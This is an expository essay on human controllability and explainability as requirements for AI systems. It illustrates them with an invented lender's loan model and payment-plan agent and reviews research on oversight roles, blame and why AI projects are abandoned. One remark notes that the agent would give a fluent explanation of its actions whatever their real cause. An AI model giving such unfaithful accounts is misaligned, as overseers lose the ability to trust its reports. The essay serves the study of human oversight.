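# Human controllability and explainability as requirements for deployed AI systems

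## What human controllability and explainability mean

Human controllability and explainability are properties that an organisation can require of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before deploying it. A system has human controllability if the people assigned to it can direct, correct or stop it in time to affect the outcome. It has explainability if someone can account for its outputs or actions in a form that a given person can use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that aviation and nuclear power have faced similar problems for decades. AI adds another difficulty because a system that learns from data follows a rule that nobody wrote down and that even its developers may be unable to state.

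From here on, the example is an invented lender that runs two AI systems. The first reads 2,000 loan applications a day and recommends approving or refusing each one. It is wrong on 3% of them, or 60 a day, where "wrong" means that a careful underwriter with the whole file would have recommended the opposite. Nobody knows in advance which 60 it will get wrong, and an officer who checked files at random would read about 33 for each mistake she found.

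The other system is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools over several steps. It corresponds with customers who have fallen behind on payments, reads their accounts and can change their payment plans. ISO/IEC (2022), published jointly by two international standards bodies, separates an AI system's prediction from the recommendations, decisions and actions that may follow it. The loan model only makes recommendations, but the agent's mistakes can reach a customer's account because no one has to approve its actions first.

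A provider is an organisation that builds or markets a system, and a deployer is one that uses it in its own work. If the lender buys the loan model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

### When a wish becomes a requirement

A requirement is a stated property that a system must have, written so that a test can show whether the system has it. In NASA's guidance on wording, "shall" marks a requirement. "The system shall be transparent" is not yet a requirement, despite the "shall", because it doesn't give a testable meaning for "transparent". A short engineering *Checklist* of the qualities of good requirements includes whether anyone can determine that the system satisfies the requirement, and a fuller copy includes whether everyone agrees on what the requirement means.

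Two testers at the lender could both apply the sentence correctly and reach opposite results. One finds a web page listing the model's data sources and error rate, and passes the system. The other looks for the reasons behind a particular refusal, finds none, and fails it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines transparency as the communication of "appropriate information" to "relevant stakeholders", which leaves someone to decide what is appropriate and who is relevant. Legislation can also leave such decisions open. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an analysis that found the European Union's AI Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

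The two testers might agree on this version: "For each application that the model recommends refusing, the system shall show the loan officer, before she decides, the three inputs that lowered the score most." A tester can open a hundred refusals and count how many display three inputs. The requirement is still incomplete, but it is now specific enough for readers to see the gap. A system could display three inputs unrelated to the score, and the lender would need a second requirement to rule that out.

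### Human controllability

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions for control, and a system must meet both. It must present its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. For example, a dashboard can meet the first condition and a stop button the second. Without the dashboard, the controller would have to guess when to press the button.

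The controller in that specification may be a human or another external agent, so a second program that shuts down the first would satisfy it. Human controllability is narrower because it requires people who are assigned to control the system and can act before the outcome is settled.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. Suppose a supervisor halts the lender's agent after it has cancelled a customer's old payment plan but before it has entered the new one. The agent has obeyed, but the customer now has no plan and owes the full balance. Designers therefore need to choose a safe state, the condition a system falls back to when someone stops it, so that stopping does no further harm. For this agent, the safe state might be that the old plan is back in force and no message is on its way to the customer. ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe, which seems right for a payment ledger, because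 the stop has not worked if nobody can tell which plan applies.

People exercise control over an AI system through oversight and overrides. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce harm. A system can be fully controllable even when nobody is overseeing it. A person overrides a system when they reject or replace its output.

### In the loop and on the loop

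Most descriptions of human control use the phrase "human in the loop", which is often vague. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces part of this vagueness to a regulation that exempted systems in which a human played a role. The exemption gave organisations an incentive to claim that a human was involved without saying what that person did.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can step in to prevent, change or override them.

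The easiest way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the loan officer goes home sick. If every recommendation needs her approval, no letters go out, and she is in the loop. If the letters go out at six o'clock unless she has stopped them, all 2,000 are sent, including the 60 wrong ones, and she is on the loop. Her screen may look identical in both designs. An older scale of automation puts the two designs at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between those levels, though the scale treats the change as one more increment.

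Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. The lender might let its agent extend a loan's term only after a supervisor approves, but let it move due dates on its own while she watches. The supervisor is then in the loop for extensions and on the loop for due dates. Saying that the agent has a human in the loop would be misleading, because that is true only of extensions.

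Timing matters as well, and Baum and Laux distinguish three arrangements for a person on the loop:

- **Synchronous.** The supervisor watches the agent work and can intervene before a change takes effect. A batch that waits overnight for review also counts, since the test is whether she can still alter the individual decision.
- **Asynchronous.** She reads last week's log and adjusts the agent's settings. Last week's customers keep whatever plans they were given.
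- **Anticipatory.** She sets limits in advance, for example that no due date may move by more than 30 days, and revises them as she sees how the agent behaves.

Only the synchronous arrangement lets her protect an individual customer from a specific mistake. When actions happen too fast to watch, limits set in advance may be the only real control, and Baum and Laux expect this to matter more as agents become more common.

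Baum and Laux assign oversight only to the on-the-loop role, because they take it to mean standing outside the process, prepared and able to intervene. Nothing happens without the person in the loop, but she may not be overseeing anything. An officer who must click "approve" 2,000 times a day, for example, may be approving without judgment. The same person may hold both roles, though this somewhat reduces her critical distance. The distinction is partly a stipulation, since Baum and Laux argue from conceptual fitness and did not survey how people use the words. Many writers will keep using "in the loop" for anyone nearby, including the annotators who label training data. But the test is very useful because an auditor can apply it to a real workflow.

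The officer's most likely lapse is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The AI Act mentions automation bias in its article on human oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints the article's text.

### Explainability and its neighbours

Like "transparent", "explainable" is incomplete until someone specifies what needs explaining and to whom. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, use the example of a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it received an accident report over a traffic message channel. The message log, which contains the report, would be enough for an engineer, but the average driver can't use it and would find a small accident symbol on the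 map more helpful.

A single refusal by the lender raises at least three such questions. The applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, the loan officer wants to know whether to follow this recommendation, and the engineer wants to know whether the model has learned a pattern it shouldn't have. One explanation will rarely answer all of them. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly advises against approaching every explanation in the same way.

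Transparency differs from explainability in that it concerns information about the system as a whole, such as its data sources, measured performance and known limitations. A lender could publish all of that and still be unable to explain to an applicant how the system reached its decision in her case.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation that produced its output. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments is interpretable because anyone can redo the sum by hand. ISO/IEC observe that a model with millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible, even when people can inspect all of them.

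To account for an output from a model that nobody can follow in this way, the lender would need a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after the model has run. Such a method might change one input at a time and record how the score moves. Leue and colleagues use the term in a second sense, which causes confusion. They call any explanation post-hoc if it arrives after the event, so even the scorecard's arithmetic becomes post-hoc when the lender sends it to the applicant a week later.

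An explanation may still be false. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which identifies grounds sufficient for the decision even if they played no part in it. Suppose the model refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but her debts were also large enough to warrant refusal. "Your debts are too high" would justify the refusal but misstate its main cause. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. The problem is more awkward with the agent, because it will give a supervisor a fluent explanation of why it moved a due date, whatever the cause was.

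ISO/IEC counts both rationales and justifications as explanations. Leue and colleagues propose narrowing the definition to "provably correct" information that measurably helps its audience understand. They base this on their reading of the literature and two imagined traffic scenarios, and the proposal suits systems that engineers can describe with a formal model. A neural network trained on past loans usually has no such model from which to prove an explanation correct, so the lender would have to estimate by testing how faithful the explanations are.

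The "measurably helps" half of their definition looks more attainable. Bohlender and Köhl warn that people can feel they have understood something when they haven't, and suggest checking what people can do after an explanation, such as whether an engineer can now find the bug. They add that even this check can mislead, because an engineer who is given the fix can repair the bug without understanding it.

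### Having one without the other

Suppose the loan model is a large neural network that gives recommendations without reasons. An officer reviews each recommendation before it takes effect and can reject it, and the head of lending can send every application to manual underwriting with one command. The lender therefore controls a model it cannot explain. ISO/IEC note that controllability can be important for such systems, whose techniques rule out full explainability.

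Now suppose the agent records an accurate reason for every change it makes to a payment plan. Each change takes effect at once, that night's collection run takes the money, and the lender has built no command to halt or reverse either step. A supervisor who reads the log the next morning can understand what happened but can't change it. If the lender also holds her responsible for the results, it has created what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

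So neither property implies the other, but explanation can make control much more useful. The officer facing the unexplained model can reject any of 2,000 recommendations, but she can only work out which 60 to reject by reading each file herself. Suppose the system shows her that it recommended refusing one applicant because of a monthly income of 320, and the payslip in the file shows 3,200. She can reject the recommendation, correct the field and run the application again. More generally, Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, a person must both understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a longer list of conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. By that standard, an officer who is exhausted or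 doesn't care is not an effective overseer, even with a clear explanation and a working stop button.

In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey distinguish explanations of how a system reached its output from explanations of why the output matters to the user's task. They argue that the second kind gives users more opportunity to steer the system. This is a position paper with an unfinished prototype, so the claim is plausible but untested. It fits the loan officer's case, though. A chart of how heavily the model weighs 400 inputs may help the engineer find a bias, but the officer benefits more from seeing a single wrong number that she has the authority to correct.

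### Three kinds of project failure

Nobody can check the claim that missing control or missing explanation makes AI projects fail without first saying what failure is. ISO/IEC define it as loss of the ability to perform as required, which describes a system. A project can fail while its model performs exactly to specification, and project failure means one of three outcomes:

- **Abandoned before use.** The lender's risk committee declines to approve the agent, and the lender shelves it.
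- **Deployed but not used.** The loan model runs every day, and the officers ignore its recommendations and decide as they did before.
- **Withdrawn after harm or legal defeat.** The agent puts customers into plans they cannot pay, or a court rules against the lender, and the lender switches it off.

These outcomes leave different records. A court defeat produces a public ruling and usually some press coverage. A shelved pilot may appear only as a line in an internal budget. If officers quietly ignore a model, someone can find out by checking the usage logs, provided the lender keeps them.

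## Why their absence is called a design failure

On an ordinary day the lender's loan model makes about 60 wrong recommendations. If an officer approves one of them and an applicant suffers for it, the lender's first instinct will probably be to blame the officer. People who call this a design failure blame the system she had to work with. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some errors in use are foreseeable. The lender can't name tomorrow's 60 applicants, but it knows roughly how many there will be. It can also expect an officer who has just agreed with 300 sound recommendations to read the next one less carefully.
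2. Engineers should judge a design partly by how it behaves when a foreseeable error happens.
3. If nobody can notice, correct or stop a system's errors, the system lacks a means of recovering from them.
4. The fault therefore lies in the design, and blaming the operator is a mistake.

Engineers already judge other machines by how they cope with foreseeable mistakes. A pilot might try to engage reverse thrust in the air, so an interlock on jet engines blocks it until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives this example and cites Harold Thimbleby in saying that deadly "human mistakes" should count as design failures. The passage is about machines that give people too much control, so the principle can support limiting human control as well as requiring it.

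The conclusion is a little too strong. A system might recover from some errors without human help, for example if a second program checks each income figure against the payslip. And an officer who has the time, the file and the authority to reject a recommendation, but approves it unread, is at fault even if the design is also flawed. A more defensible version is that designers must provide a realistic way to recover from foreseeable errors, and operators are responsible for using it. Most of the disagreement is then about what counts as realistic.

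### Why watching a machine is hard

The officer has to watch for mistakes while the model does the work. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why such jobs are often harder than the ones they replace. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automated because they considered operators unreliable. But the operators still had to check the machine and do whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

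Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" illustrates the problem with an operator who takes over a process by hand. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but his skill fades after a long period of only monitoring. He then takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target, and then he can't easily tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings.

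Monitoring a system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer could likewise tick a box to confirm that she has read the file without taking in what it says.

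A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to confirm that the decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If a loan model is more accurate than the loan officer who reviews its decisions, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust her judgment when the two disagree.

One answer is that the loan officer may have information the model lacks. If she can see a payslip for 3,200 beside an input of 320, she doesn't need to be the better underwriter to know the recommendation is unsound. Bainbridge's problem is worst when the person has only the same information as the machine and is less able to use it. A loan file also doesn't change while the officer thinks about it, so she is under less time pressure than a chemical plant operator, though she is probably just as bored.

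Designers can foresee these limits as easily as a model's error rate, so they can predict that a safety plan will fail if it needs people to do what people are known to do badly. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, say that early versions of Tesla's Autopilot seemed to rest on the unrealistic expectation that drivers could return to full alertness and take over when the system met something unforeseen.

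### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it, and whose blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's two main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor "except for human failures".

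The operators made mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Elish complains that much of the coverage focused on the operators and paid less attention to the control room's designers and to the managers who had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

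Rules can also determine in advance who takes the blame. Elish writes that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilots then fail to recover, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilots can be said to have failed. A software firm could similarly shift blame to the lender by selling the loan model "subject to human review". Every wrong refusal would then count as a failure of review, even if the officer had no way to spot it.

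Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses, and Elish notes that the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned fault. Elish chose a few famous cases, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are, but they do show that it is risky to end an investigation at "human error".

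### Tracking and tracing

If it is unfair to hold people responsible for systems they can't control, we need to know how much control would make it fair. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that such control takes more than having someone in the loop. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to control anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

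Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A clear example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the animal, the classifier would have to change its answer when the animal changed, but not when only the scenery did.

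Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant largely because of her postcode, while the loan officers care about whether she can repay. The lender could change the postcode, leave her income and debts alone, and run the application again. If the model then approves her, it was responding to something other than her ability to repay. An ordinary accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, because postcodes may have predicted last year's defaults quite well.

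Tracing requires that someone can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who can properly answer for it. The standard example is a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and a machine. A pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check, responsibility for a later collision can trace back to him. If he checks properly and the system still fails him, responsibility may trace back to its designers. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible. In the lender's case, a supervisor who never asked whether she could reverse the agent's changes bears some of the blame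 when she can't. If the software firm told her she could, and the command fails during the nightly collection run, the blame shifts to the firm.

These conditions demand less than human controllability in one respect. The system may track the reasons of a designer or legislator instead of the operator's, so a machine that nobody can interrupt could still qualify. The conditions also don't specify which reasons are relevant, so two testers who disagree about whether a postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan will disagree about whether the loan model passes.

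Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that future AI systems should treat human controllability as a prerequisite. In their view, meaningful control combines human understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility, and a system undermines it when its algorithms overrule a person's corrections. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, so it is no more testable as a requirement than "transparent" was.

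### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one. He thinks the ten-level scale of automation is misleading, because on that scale more automation always means less human control. A designer who thinks in those terms might worry that keeping people in control means giving up some automation.

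He illustrates this with four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief:

- A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount. It has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A machine chooses the doses from the time of day and readings from body sensors. This adds automation but no control, and the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
- The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lockout of six to ten minutes prevents an overdose. She has a lot of control with little automation.
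- The patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose and prevent an overdose. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of these pumps at once. This design is high on both dimensions.

The fourth pump works because the patient knows how much pain she is in and the machine can calculate a safe dose. The lender's agent could work similarly, preparing thousands of payment plans while a supervisor sees each pending change and can reverse it with one command.

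Shneiderman's examples show that more automation doesn't always mean less control, but they don't show that every system can have high levels of both. He says only that designers should often aim for that. He also lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so a lender doesn't yet have such a measure of how much control its design provides.

Wei Xu's framework in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) takes a wider view of design. It is a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, and Xu argues that developers must work on all three together. Human controllability falls under human factors. Explanation falls under all three, with the mechanism that produces it under technology, the user's ability to interpret it under human factors, and transparency under ethics. At the lender, engineers could finish their part, a tool that lists influential inputs,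 without anyone checking whether officers understand the list.

A later version of the framework adds levels for the individual user, the organisation, its wider network of systems, and society. This helps with cases like Three Mile Island, where some of the causes lay in how managers ran the plant. If the lender gives each officer 20 seconds per file, redesigning their screens won't help much, because the failure is in the staffing plan. Xu's framework is a guide to where to look for failures, but it offers little proof. His claim that adoption falters when developers neglect human factors is a prediction about projects, and the triangle itself is not evidence for it.

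### The case for doing without

One good reason to doubt that every system needs human control and explanation is that an unexplained tool may be better than the alternative. Suppose careful trials found that officers working alone got 5% of applications wrong, or 100 a day, while the model got 60 wrong. Rejecting the model because nobody can explain it would then mean 40 more mistakes a day. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, and London holds that proven accuracy can justify using a tool even when nobody understands its workings.

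I find no fault in the arithmetic, but loans differ from aspirin in an important way.

 

A doctor can usually see whether a patient gets better and stop the treatment if he doesn't. The lender has less to go on. An applicant it wrongly approves may default within a year or two, but one it wrongly refuses never gets the loan, so she can't show that she would have repaid it. That makes the model's accuracy on refusals hard to prove. London's argument also leaves the requirement for human control intact, because a doctor who can't explain a drug can still withdraw it.

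A related worry is that insisting on an interpretable model will make the results worse. Bainbridge accepted a similar tradeoff in 1983, writing that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods the operator can follow, even when they aren't the most efficient. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict. She argues that with well-structured data and meaningful variables, such as income and missed payments, an interpretable model can often be as accurate as an opaque one.

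The lender can build a scorecard and test both models on the same applications, so it doesn't have to settle this in general. If the scorecard is wrong on 3.2% of applications, it makes 64 mistakes a day, compared with the opaque model's 60. Officers who can follow the scorecard's arithmetic would make up the difference by catching four of the 64, as long as they didn't overturn any correct recommendations. Rudin's argument helps much less with the agent, because a scorecard can't write to customers.

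Airbags protect people because they deploy without anyone's approval. A driver asked to approve one would respond too late. Shneiderman puts airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the systems that need rapid action without human intervention, and he expects them to be designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. People control an airbag beforehand, when they decide what should set it off. Bainbridge is stricter about very fast failures in industrial plants. She says they need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

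The exception doesn't cover much of the lender's work. No customer needs a new payment plan within milliseconds, so a designer who lets the agent's changes take effect instantly has chosen to give the supervisor no time to review them.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that people who intervene can make things worse. The operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that were working properly, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had left it alone. This could easily happen with the loan model, which makes 1,940 sound recommendations and 60 wrong ones each day. If an officer catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects more than 30 sound ones, she adds more errors than she removes. Thirty is only about 1.5% of the sound recommendations, so she can be right about the great majority of files and still do harm overall.

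Bad interventions often have causes that a designer can fix. The Three Mile Island operators acted on a misleading reading, and a direct indicator of the water level might have led them to leave the pumps on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Even so, review may not help. Giving each officer a veto is a poor design if officers can't tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, even if it appears to offer a lot of control.

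### When the argument holds

For control over individual decisions, the argument holds when the foreseeable errors are serious, when a person has time to act or the designer could reasonably give her some, and when she can be expected to prevent more harm than she causes. The loan model can meet all three conditions, because a letter can wait until the evening and an officer can compare the application with the payslip. An airbag must deploy too quickly for a person to intervene, so it does not meet the second. A design that shows the officer only the model's score probably does not meet the third, and the lender should improve the information she sees before relying on her veto.

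The power to stop a whole system needs less justification than the power to override individual decisions. A head of lending can notice that refusals have doubled overnight and send every application to manual underwriting without being better than the model at judging any single application. So the lender would still want a stop command even if its officers were worse than the model at judging individual cases, provided it had a safe fallback.

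The case for explainability is narrower than the case for controllability. It applies only when someone needs the system's reasons in order to do something, such as find an error, correct it or challenge a decision, and has no easier way to do it. Shneiderman gives the example of a phone camera that focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it. The user can see the mistake on the screen and correct it by touching the person's face, so she doesn't need an explanation of the focusing algorithm. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he suggests that it is better to prevent the need for explanations, using visual controls that let people follow a process as it happens.

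A wrong loan refusal looks the same as a right one, and the lender may never find out which it was. The loan officer therefore needs to know what the system's recommendation was based on, and the applicant needs to know what to dispute. The explanation also has to be accurate. If it cites high debts when the postcode was decisive, the officer may confirm the debts and approve a refusal she would otherwise have questioned.

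## What studies of failed AI projects show

A loan officer who can't see why the model recommended a refusal will miss some bad refusals. That harms applicants, but it doesn't necessarily end the project, since a lender can keep running a flawed system for years. *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)* (Xu, Gao and Dainoff, 2023) goes further, claiming that many AI projects fail, often because developers neglect human factors. Its examples include "lack of explainability and controllability", poor user experience, unmet user needs and neglect of ethics.

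To justify the word "often", someone would have to take a set of failed projects, find out why each one failed, and count how many lacked explanation or control. Xu and colleagues instead reviewed the literature on human-centred AI, built a framework from it and applied the framework to a case study of automated driving. The only citation in their sentence about failure comes straight after the words "Many AI projects fail", so the list of causes has no citation.

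*Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) is about mistakes by AI systems rather than failed projects. It collects reported failures and argues that future ones will be more frequent and more serious. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), lists 16 failures between 1959 and 2016, including mistakes by systems from successful projects. For example, it counts a game lost by a Go program of world-champion standard, and it also lists the program's victory over the champion among the year's advances in AI.

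Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divide failures into mistakes a system makes while learning and mistakes it makes in use. An example of the first kind is a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the backgrounds of the photographs. This division doesn't show whether a person could have noticed or stopped the mistake. Their list of failures also doesn't record causes, and it includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so it can't be used to measure how common a cause is.

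The claim is the judgment of three researchers in psychology departments. It may well be right, but evidence for it has to come from other sources.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

For its 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, the American research organisation RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. It didn't measure how many fail, and interviews of this kind couldn't show that. Several articles nevertheless cite the report for the claim that 80% or more of AI projects fail, and TechSpot, a technology news site, presented the figure as the report's own finding.

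In its newsletter, RAND introduces the figure with "by some estimates" and adds that the rate is twice that of IT projects without AI. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* also attributes the number to research that RAND cites. The figure therefore comes from other people's estimates and is hard to use without their definitions of a project and a failure. If the lender builds six trial models to keep the best one, it could report a failure rate of 83% or zero, depending on whether it counts the five rejected models as failures.

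Other well-known figures measure different things. *Why AI Projects Fail*, from the American engineering school MSOE, quotes a prediction by the consulting firm Gartner that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. This is a forecast, so it doesn't show how many projects were actually abandoned. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites a report that only 16% of AI initiatives have scaled across the enterprise. The other 84% have not necessarily failed. If the lender uses its loan model only for car loans, for example, and the model works well there, the project hasn't failed even though it hasn't scaled across the enterprise.

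Even a reliable failure rate wouldn't identify the causes of failure. If 80% of projects failed, missing explanations could account for nearly all of those failures or almost none.

### What the builders blame

RAND's interviews do ask about causes. The report groups the failures that its industry interviewees described under five headings:

- **Leadership.** The people in charge misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that AI is supposed to solve, or aren't prepared for the time and cost of getting their data into shape.
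- **Bottom-up failures.** These start with the technical staff. One of RAND's recommendations is to focus on the problem and not the technology.
- **Data.** The organisation doesn't have the data it needs.
- **Infrastructure.** The organisation invests too little in it.
- **Immature technology.** The problem is beyond what AI can currently do.

Explainability and controllability are not on the list or among the headings for the academic interviews. Those headings concern prestige, badly structured data and the incentives to publish.

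This counts somewhat against Xu and colleagues. If risk committees often rejected finished models because nobody could explain them, the engineers who built those models would presumably know and complain. Sixty-five people is a reasonable number to ask, and all of them had at least five years in the field.

But builders are poorly placed to see what happens after they deliver a model. Suppose the lender's managers ask for a model that predicts defaults, and the loan officers ignore it because it gives no reasons. The officers would say that the model lacked explanations. An engineer, if she heard about it at all, might say that management had miscommunicated the problem. RAND would then have classified a missing explanation as a leadership failure. Since the interviewees were data scientists and engineers, we can't determine from the study how often this happens.

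Observing projects as they happen avoids some of these problems. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a study in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Karunakaran traces the projects' shortcomings to very early interactions between developers and other employees. This finding is closer to the "unmet user needs" on Xu and colleagues' list than to explanation or control, though an officer who needs to see reasons would also say so in an early conversation. The researchers saw events that interviewees might have forgotten or described too neatly, but only at one company.

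### Systems withdrawn in public

The most direct evidence on why organisations give up on AI systems comes from Chappidi and Singh. They define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system, which covers both a shelved pilot and a product pulled after a scandal. They read roughly 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories before looking for real cases.

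Chappidi and Singh took their public cases from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced record of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes how the organisation responded, using words such as "termination", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. After reading these, they excluded 52, some because they didn't really involve AI and others because the organisation had only updated the system or brought it back. This left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the repository.

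Organisations had abandoned 77 of the 91, or 85%, after deployment. The repository depends on public reports, which rarely cover projects shelved before use, so this figure does not show that most abandoned AI projects reach deployment.

The same selection affects the reasons. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, and about half of those involved bias and about half involved privacy. Chappidi and Singh point out that this is to be expected from a database built to record harm. They don't say how many cases involved a loss of human control. They coded 38 as having legal or regulatory causes, and some of these might have arisen because an organisation couldn't explain a decision, but the category doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

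Excluding systems that came back may make the sample understate how much trouble missing controls cause, because organisations can often add them. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from the algorithm it uses to screen job applicants and kept using the rest. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe and continued in Pittsburgh. It makes sense to leave such cases out of a study of abandonment, but the same rule can exclude withdrawals caused by a missing control. If the lender withdrew its agent after a run of bad payment plans, added an undo command, and relaunched it a month later, the missing control would clearly have caused the withdrawal, but the case wouldn't be among the 91.

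Organisations' public statements about why a project ended also need some caution, because organisations have obvious motives to mention the less embarrassing reason. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, worried that it would spread misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson discussed only the cost of maintaining it. Both reasons may have mattered.

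### Projects abandoned in private

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and workshops, to learn about projects that never made the news. The 28 responses they kept described 12 abandoned projects, 5 that respondents thought the organisation should have abandoned but didn't, and 23 that respondents considered justified.

The reasons in the survey look very different from those in the public cases. The survey column below combines the 12 abandoned projects with the 5 that continued against the respondent's judgment.

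| Kind of factor | Public cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

These numbers come from Chappidi and Singh's summary table. Their text gives slightly different numbers for several of the public categories, and 3 cases instead of 10 for organisational dynamics. The contrast between the columns is large enough that these discrepancies don't change it. Ethical concerns dominate the public cases but rarely appear in the survey, where teams mostly had problems with data, evaluation, money and management.

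Nine of the 12 abandoned projects stopped at or before model evaluation. Four teams had no reliable record of the right answers, so they couldn't properly check the system's output. The lender has the same difficulty with applicants it refuses. Five teams cited insufficient support from leaders, and five cited changing priorities. These results fit RAND's list fairly well.

#### The missing box

None of the 12 teams reported a lack of explainability, but I think this is weak evidence against Xu and colleagues. Respondents chose their reasons from lists based on the six categories, and explainability isn't in any of them. The closest mention in the paper is a remark that complex models can require sophisticated interpretability techniques, which is given as a reason that models are technically hard to build. A few answers don't match any listed factor, so respondents could apparently add their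 own, but people are much less likely to write in a reason than to tick one.

 

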